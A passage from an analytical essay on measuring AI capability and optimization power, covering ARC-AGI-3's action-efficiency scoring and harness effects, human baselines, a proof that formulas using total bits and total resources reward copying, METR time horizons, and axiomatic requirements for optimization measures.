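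More selective searching did earn points in a preview contest in summer 2025. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and concentrated on those. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the states it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both explored as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

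In the official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human on a level. This saves money, and the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible because an agent that finished a level right at the limit would get only 4% for it. But an agent stopped on one level cannot play the later ones. An agent that needed six times the human's actions on the first of five levels and then matched the human on the rest would score 93.5% without the limit and zero with it.

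### Thinking costs nothing

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing and risk as resources an agent might use, and treats the number of actions as a single measure of all four. The action count reflects data and risk fairly well, because more moves mean more observations and more chances to lose, but it does not reflect computing. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes and use any tools it has without lowering its score.

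Suppose a level takes 20 moves, with four options at each, and only one sequence wins. There are 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, as many as the 40-bit lock has combinations. Trying them all in the game would be hopeless, but an agent that had worked out the rules could simulate every sequence internally, then play the winning one and get full marks. A second agent with the same design but a slower computer might have to give up before finding it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore passes the brute-force test only for search in the game, not for search inside the agent.

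Internal search helps an agent only if the agent understands the game, and it has to learn the rules by playing. Agents do use internal search when they can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes a test in which OpenAI's model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

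The score also leaves out what an agent learned before the game, although Chollet's formula puts priors in the denominator. The foundation instead tries to hold priors constant by using unfamiliar games that require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. This works only if the games used for scoring are kept secret. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, which is little evidence of intelligence.

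Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent developers from training a model on millions of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from the second one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colors by the right names, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't say which color each number stood for.

The foundation reports the cost of a run separately and plots it against the score on its leaderboard, so a program that solves almost nothing can't win just by being cheap to run. If a program that pressed random buttons scored 0.01% and cost 50 cents to run, it would get 0.02 percentage points per dollar, more than three times as many as the best run of GPT-6 Astra.

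### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official tests with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the best score was 30.2% by late July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

Part of that jump came from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out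 that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's official 7.8%, which people were comparing, came from different tests. Sol's 7.8% is more fairly compared with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still eight times as high.

The table shows Astra's results at each setting for how much it reasons, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
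|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

More reasoning generally made the runs cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves and each move costs money. Yudkowsky's partial ordering is therefore almost enough to pick the best setting. On the Standard harness, maximum effort had both the highest score and the lowest cost. With the adapter, maximum effort again cost the least, and only high effort scored better. Choosing between those two means judging whether the extra 1.3 percentage points are worth about $1,500.

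ARC Prize's *Results* shows how close the leading models had come to the maximum score by November. The next table compares their highest listed scores with their scores on the Standard harness. The Standard harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for GPT-6 Astra's.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
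| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Standard harness but third on the other. The score measures a model and its harness together, so which model is better depends on which harness we consider fair.

The foundation also runs a contest that, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, sets strict limits on the computing entries can use. These limits add a fixed budget, which the score itself lacks. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

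Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had predicted that AI agents would still need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. Much of the difference in scores now comes from whether a model finishes a level at all.

### Measuring against people

Dividing by human actions gives the score a natural unit, because a move in a game is the same for a person and an AI agent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns against definitions built on words such as "memory", which mean different things for people and for AI agents.

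The cost of playing is much harder to compare. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game across the 55-game test set. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, but most of that pays for their time. ARC Prize estimates that as much electricity as a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra is about 27 times as expensive as a person based on testers' pay, and about 500,000 times based on the brain's energy use. Counting moves avoids having to choose between these two measures of human cost.

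The drawback is that someone has to measure human performance on every new task. The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games, in 2,893 attempts. At $13 each, those attempts would have cost about $37,000 before bonuses, roughly as much as two of Astra's runs. Each game needed about ten people who had never seen it, and at least two of them had to finish it.

The score also depends on which human the foundation chooses as the baseline. At first it used the second-best player on each level, but a lucky early choice could give that player an unbeatable action count. The foundation switched to the median player in April 2026. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player needed 14, the switch would raise the level score of an AI that took 20 from 25% to 49%.

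The median includes only players who finished the level. In the public game sp80, only two of 12 players reached the end, and under the foundation's rule for an even number of finishers, the slower of the two sets the standard for the final level. Scoring 100% therefore means playing much better than the average person. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The limit of 1.15 hides differences between the most efficient agents. At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. An agent gets the largest bonus once it uses 13% fewer actions than the standard, so a future model that needed only a tenth as many actions as Astra would score almost the same. Raising the limit would separate their scores, but would also give more weight to lucky shortcuts.

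Tasks that no person can finish have no human step count to divide by. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. It seems hard to establish a typical number of steps for creating such ideas.

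## Why no formula in total bits and total resources passes both tests

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level separately, so an agent gains nothing by playing more games. Most of the formulas for optimization start instead from two totals, the bits a system achieves and the resources it uses. Adjusting the exponents or taking logarithms repeatedly made a formula pass one test but fail the other, because any formula that uses only these totals and ranks mind B above a thermostat must also reward copies of the thermostat.

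### The proof

Suppose a score depends only on total bits O and total resources R, and that more bits never lower it and more resources never raise it. Suppose it also passes the thermostat test by ranking mind B above the thermostat. Mind B's operations could instead run two billion thermostats in separate rooms, as we saw with fixed budgets.

| System | Bits (O) | Operations (R) |
|---|---|---|
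| One thermostat | 5 | 1,000 |
| Mind B | 80 | 2×10¹² |
| Two billion thermostats in separate rooms | 10¹⁰ | 2×10¹² |

The rest takes three steps:

1. The two billion thermostats use as many operations as mind B and achieve more bits, so they score at least as high as mind B.
2. Mind B scores higher than one thermostat.
3. The two billion thermostats therefore score higher than one thermostat, although their design is the same.

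Copying raised the score, so the formula fails the brute-force test. This holds for any exponents, logarithms or penalty per operation, for bits alone, and for formulas that set a minimum number of total bits or stop rising above some level. In practice, far fewer copies are enough. For example, three thermostats outscored mind B when we raised the bits to the tenth power.

### What the proof assumes

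The thermostat must have a higher ratio of bits to operations than mind B. Otherwise, running as many thermostats as mind B's operations allow would not achieve more bits than mind B does. If the thermostat needed more than 125 billion operations, mind B would have the higher ratio, and O/R would rank mind B first without rewarding copies.

Mind B also uses a whole multiple of the thermostat's operations. If there were a remainder, we could round the number of copies down, and the copies would still achieve far more bits than mind B with slightly fewer operations.

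Finally, bits and resources must add up over separate tasks. Operations add up, but elapsed time doesn't if the copies run side by side. In that case, copying adds bits without adding time, which makes the problem worse.

Whether bits from separate tasks add up depends on how we judge the combined result. A 2018 forum post, *A universal score for optimizers*, describes an agent that picks a number from 1 to 10 and earns that many points. Picking 8 is worth 1.74 bits, because three of the ten choices do at least as well. Suppose the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times. If we judge each game separately, 9 of the 100 possible pairs do at least as well in both, so the score is 3.47 bits. If only the total matters, 15 pairs reach at least 16 points, so the score is 2.74 bits. Even then, the score grows by about 0.6 bits per game in a long series, although the agent only repeats one good move.

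The two methods agree for the thermostats. Each thermostat reaches the single best temperature band, so no other combination of temperatures does as well, and every room adds exactly 5 bits.

One could also reject the brute-force test. Two billion thermostats heat two billion rooms, and a measure of how much a system accomplishes should count them all. The proof is a problem only for a score meant to show how capable a design is.

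### If copying must change nothing

Suppose copying a mind must not change the score. Two copies of mind A on separate tasks achieve 80 bits with two trillion operations, which are mind B's totals. The pair must therefore score the same as mind B. It must also score the same as a single mind A, so minds A and B must tie.

The same argument applies to any two systems with equal ratios. If one uses R₁ operations and the other R₂, then R₂ copies of the first and R₁ copies of the second have the same total operations and total bits. The score can therefore depend only on O/R. If it also rises with bits, it ranks all systems in the same order as O/R does, with the thermostat far above both minds.

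Economists want this property when they measure productivity, since two identical factories are no more productive than one. In *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, O'Donnell (2026) defines productivity as the ratio of an output quantity to an input quantity. By that definition, the thermostat is more productive than mind B, though it isn't more capable.

### One task made of ten million easy ones

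The proof also applies to the program that prints alternating digits. That program doesn't use copies, but printing a longer string repeats the same kind of choice, which has the same effect. Each digit after the first is a choice between two options, which is worth one bit and takes about one operation. Any formula that ranks mind B above a program that makes one such choice must rank a program that makes two trillion of them at least as high as mind B.

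The work is just as easy to split, since two people could each write half of the string if they agreed on the first digit. Yudkowsky came close to this point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he told Toby that a less able mind might have trouble turning the all-or-nothing test into a "local bit-fixer". Once a mind can check each digit separately, the remaining tasks are easy.

Suppose the 40-bit combination lock has four dials with 1,024 positions each. If each dial clicks at the right position, finding the combination takes at most 4,096 attempts instead of up to 1.1 trillion, but opening the lock still counts as 40 bits of optimization.

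### Scoring the hardest single task

The proof doesn't apply to measures that use more information than the two totals. For example, we could apply a difficulty threshold to each task, or score a system by the hardest task it can do. With the hardest-task score, two billion thermostats would still score 5 bits and mind B would score 80.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses this approach for its time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects the agent to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is not a 1,000-hour task but "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". A task must be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces.

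The rule also excludes searching for needles in a ten-million-word haystack, because many people or AI calls could each search a part. Similarly, the silent lock's 40 bits can't be found separately, but a thousand machines could each try a thousandth of the combinations. More copies or more blind draws help much less with METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems.

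Somebody still has to decide what counts as one task. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that Deep Blue had to optimize every game. METR's rule would probably treat a single game as one task, because each move depends on the opponent's reply, and a thousand games as a thousand tasks. But whether a task counts as splittable can depend on what people know. To someone with a tester that only accepts or rejects whole strings, the alternating string looks like one enormous task. If somebody discovers how to split it, every system's score on it should fall, even though the systems haven't changed.

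Collaboration also makes very long tasks hard to define. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most human tasks that take months require collaboration. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon should be able to finish a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

### Averaging over distinct tasks

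Averaging also stops copies from adding up, but it creates an incentive to copy the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, one of which is controlling a room's temperature. The thermostat gets 5 bits on that task and none on the others, for an average of 0.5. Mind B also gets 5 bits on that task and 80 on each of the other nine, for an average of 72.5. If the designer adds the same task for 90 other rooms, the thermostat's average rises to 4.55 and mind B's falls to 11.75. A mind that was just as good at the other nine tasks but couldn't control a heater would have a lower average than the thermostat once there were 145 rooms.

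Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose making similar tasks share their weight. The designer chooses a measure of the distance between any two tasks, and a formula turns the distances into weights. Every task should get some weight, and nearly identical tasks should get nearly equal weights. Adding a near-copy of a task should affect only the weights of tasks close to it.

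A stricter condition would give a group of near-copies the same total weight as the single task they resemble, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with treating near-copies equally. Suppose there is one task X and a group of three near-copies, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, with Y₂ and Y₃ much closer to each other than to Y₁. Under this condition, X and the group get half the weight each. Within the group, Y₂ and Y₃ count as one task, so Y₁ gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. Y₁ then has twice the weight of Y₂, however similar the two are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep equal treatment and give up the stricter condition.

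Their method can calculate the weights but not the distances between tasks. The designer has to decide whether heating two rooms with different heaters is nearly the same task, and whether heating either room is similar to keeping a greenhouse warm.

Using a median or a minimum instead of an average would also leave the thermostats at 5 bits if every task were a room. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that these are the only kinds of summary we can use if we have only an order of preference, because ranks from different moments can't be added together. It calls the choice among them another free parameter.

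### Equal budgets

The proof does not apply to comparisons at equal budgets if every system faces the same tasks and has the same resources for each one, because extra thermostats then have no new rooms to heat.

Copies can still help on a single task that leaves room for improvement, but usually with diminishing returns. In a July study of AI agents that optimize software, METR (2026) asks why, if an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, we can't run it twice for twice the gain. METR answers that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run on the same problem has fewer of these left to find, so the agent does better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

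METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Six AI runs each cost more than $10,000, mostly for experiments. METR estimated that the agents kept up with people only on budgets up to a limit between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The best agents would therefore beat people on a $1,000 budget but lose to them on a $10,000 budget.

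We could avoid choosing a budget by fixing the result and comparing the resources each system needs to reach it, an option METR (2026) lists in a survey of ability metrics. Mind B reaches 80 bits with two trillion operations, and the thermostat never does. But the ranking then depends on the target. If the target is 5 bits in a room, the thermostat ranks higher because it needs only 1,000 operations. METR also lists measuring each system at the point where its returns level off, but some systems' returns never level off.

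### Comparing with a reference system

Another approach is to measure each system against a fixed reference, such as a person. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people catch up with an agent. If people gain 1% for every $2,500 spent and an agent's improvement levels off at 1.2%, the agent's horizon is $3,000.

The result depends on which people the agent is compared with. If people's improvements cost twice as much, that agent's horizon would be $6,000. METR expects such an error to affect all agents in roughly the same proportion, so it may matter little for ranking them. METR's January note describes similar choices behind time horizons. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of people's completion times would increase measured task lengths by about 25% on average. METR hired skilled professionals but says top engineers would have been faster.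 An expenditure horizon has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget.

The reference can also be a pool of other AI systems, as in Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when it loses. Copying one system can then distort the pool. Rock, paper and scissors are equally good against each other, but if we add ten more copies of rock, paper wins 11 of its 12 matches even though it hasn't changed. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo can be vulnerable to clones, while a voting rule called Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when clones join, though someone still has to choose the original pool.

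The number of bits depends on a reference, because bits compare an outcome with what chance would produce. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post, replaces the equal probabilities in Yudkowsky's count with those expected if the system did nothing. In an example from the comments, a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a cleaning robot, so a robot that tidies it achieves 11 bits. If the chance were one in a million, the same robot would achieve about 20 bits. One commenter objected that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically".

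A reply to *A universal score for optimizers* suggests a default that deals with copying. It compares the agent with randomly chosen programs instead of random moves. A short program that always picks 9 beats the agent that always picks 8, however many games they play. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of drawing that program, the agent can never score more than about 20 bits. Likewise, one short program could control two billion rooms, so the rooms' bits would no longer be added together. But the chance of drawing a given program depends on the programming language, so somebody has to choose a reference machine.

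### Published requirements for a measure

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* appeared three months later and asked what any measure of optimization should satisfy. It uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and compares the expected utility of an action with that of the default. The sequel lists six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the measure.
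2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chances.

The sequel proves that any measure satisfying all six requirements must be expected utility, measured relative to the default in some choice of unit. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This becomes an impossibility result only if we add the sequel's informal seventh requirement, that the measure offer something interesting beyond expected utility.

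Yudkowsky's bits meet the second, third and sixth requirements and fail the others. Suppose three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. The gamble scores higher because bits measure how rare the best outcome is and ignore how much better it is than the second best.

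The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that meets every requirement except the sixth. It is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. The sequel measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities whose result depends on the direction of the comparison. In the direction the sequel uses, a thermostat that never missed would score infinity, because it rules out 31 temperature bands that were possible by default. In the other direction it would score 5 bits, and the scores of copies in separate rooms would add up as before.

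*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) sets requirements for how outcomes should change as an optimizer becomes more powerful. With no power, outcomes keep their default probabilities. As power grows without limit, the probabilities concentrate on the best states, and the expected value approaches the maximum. Blind search meets all these requirements if we define its power as the number of draws after the first, so the requirements don't distinguish a better design from more draws.

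None of these requirements involves resources. Economists who study inefficiency include resources in their requirements, and they have also found conflicts. *Axiomatic Foundations of Inefficiency Measurement on Space* (Russell and Schworm, 2009) considers four types of requirement and presents two impossibility results. One requirement is that an index take a particular value exactly when a producer is fully efficient. Another is that small changes in quantities or technology cause only small changes in the index. Russell and Schworm explain in later work that no index can meet both.

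The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that future work also require the optimization in two independent events to add up, as information does in Claude Shannon's theory. The proof makes the same assumption about bits. A measure that met this requirement would give two billion thermostats two billion times the score of one, and no formula combining that score with total operations could pass both tests.
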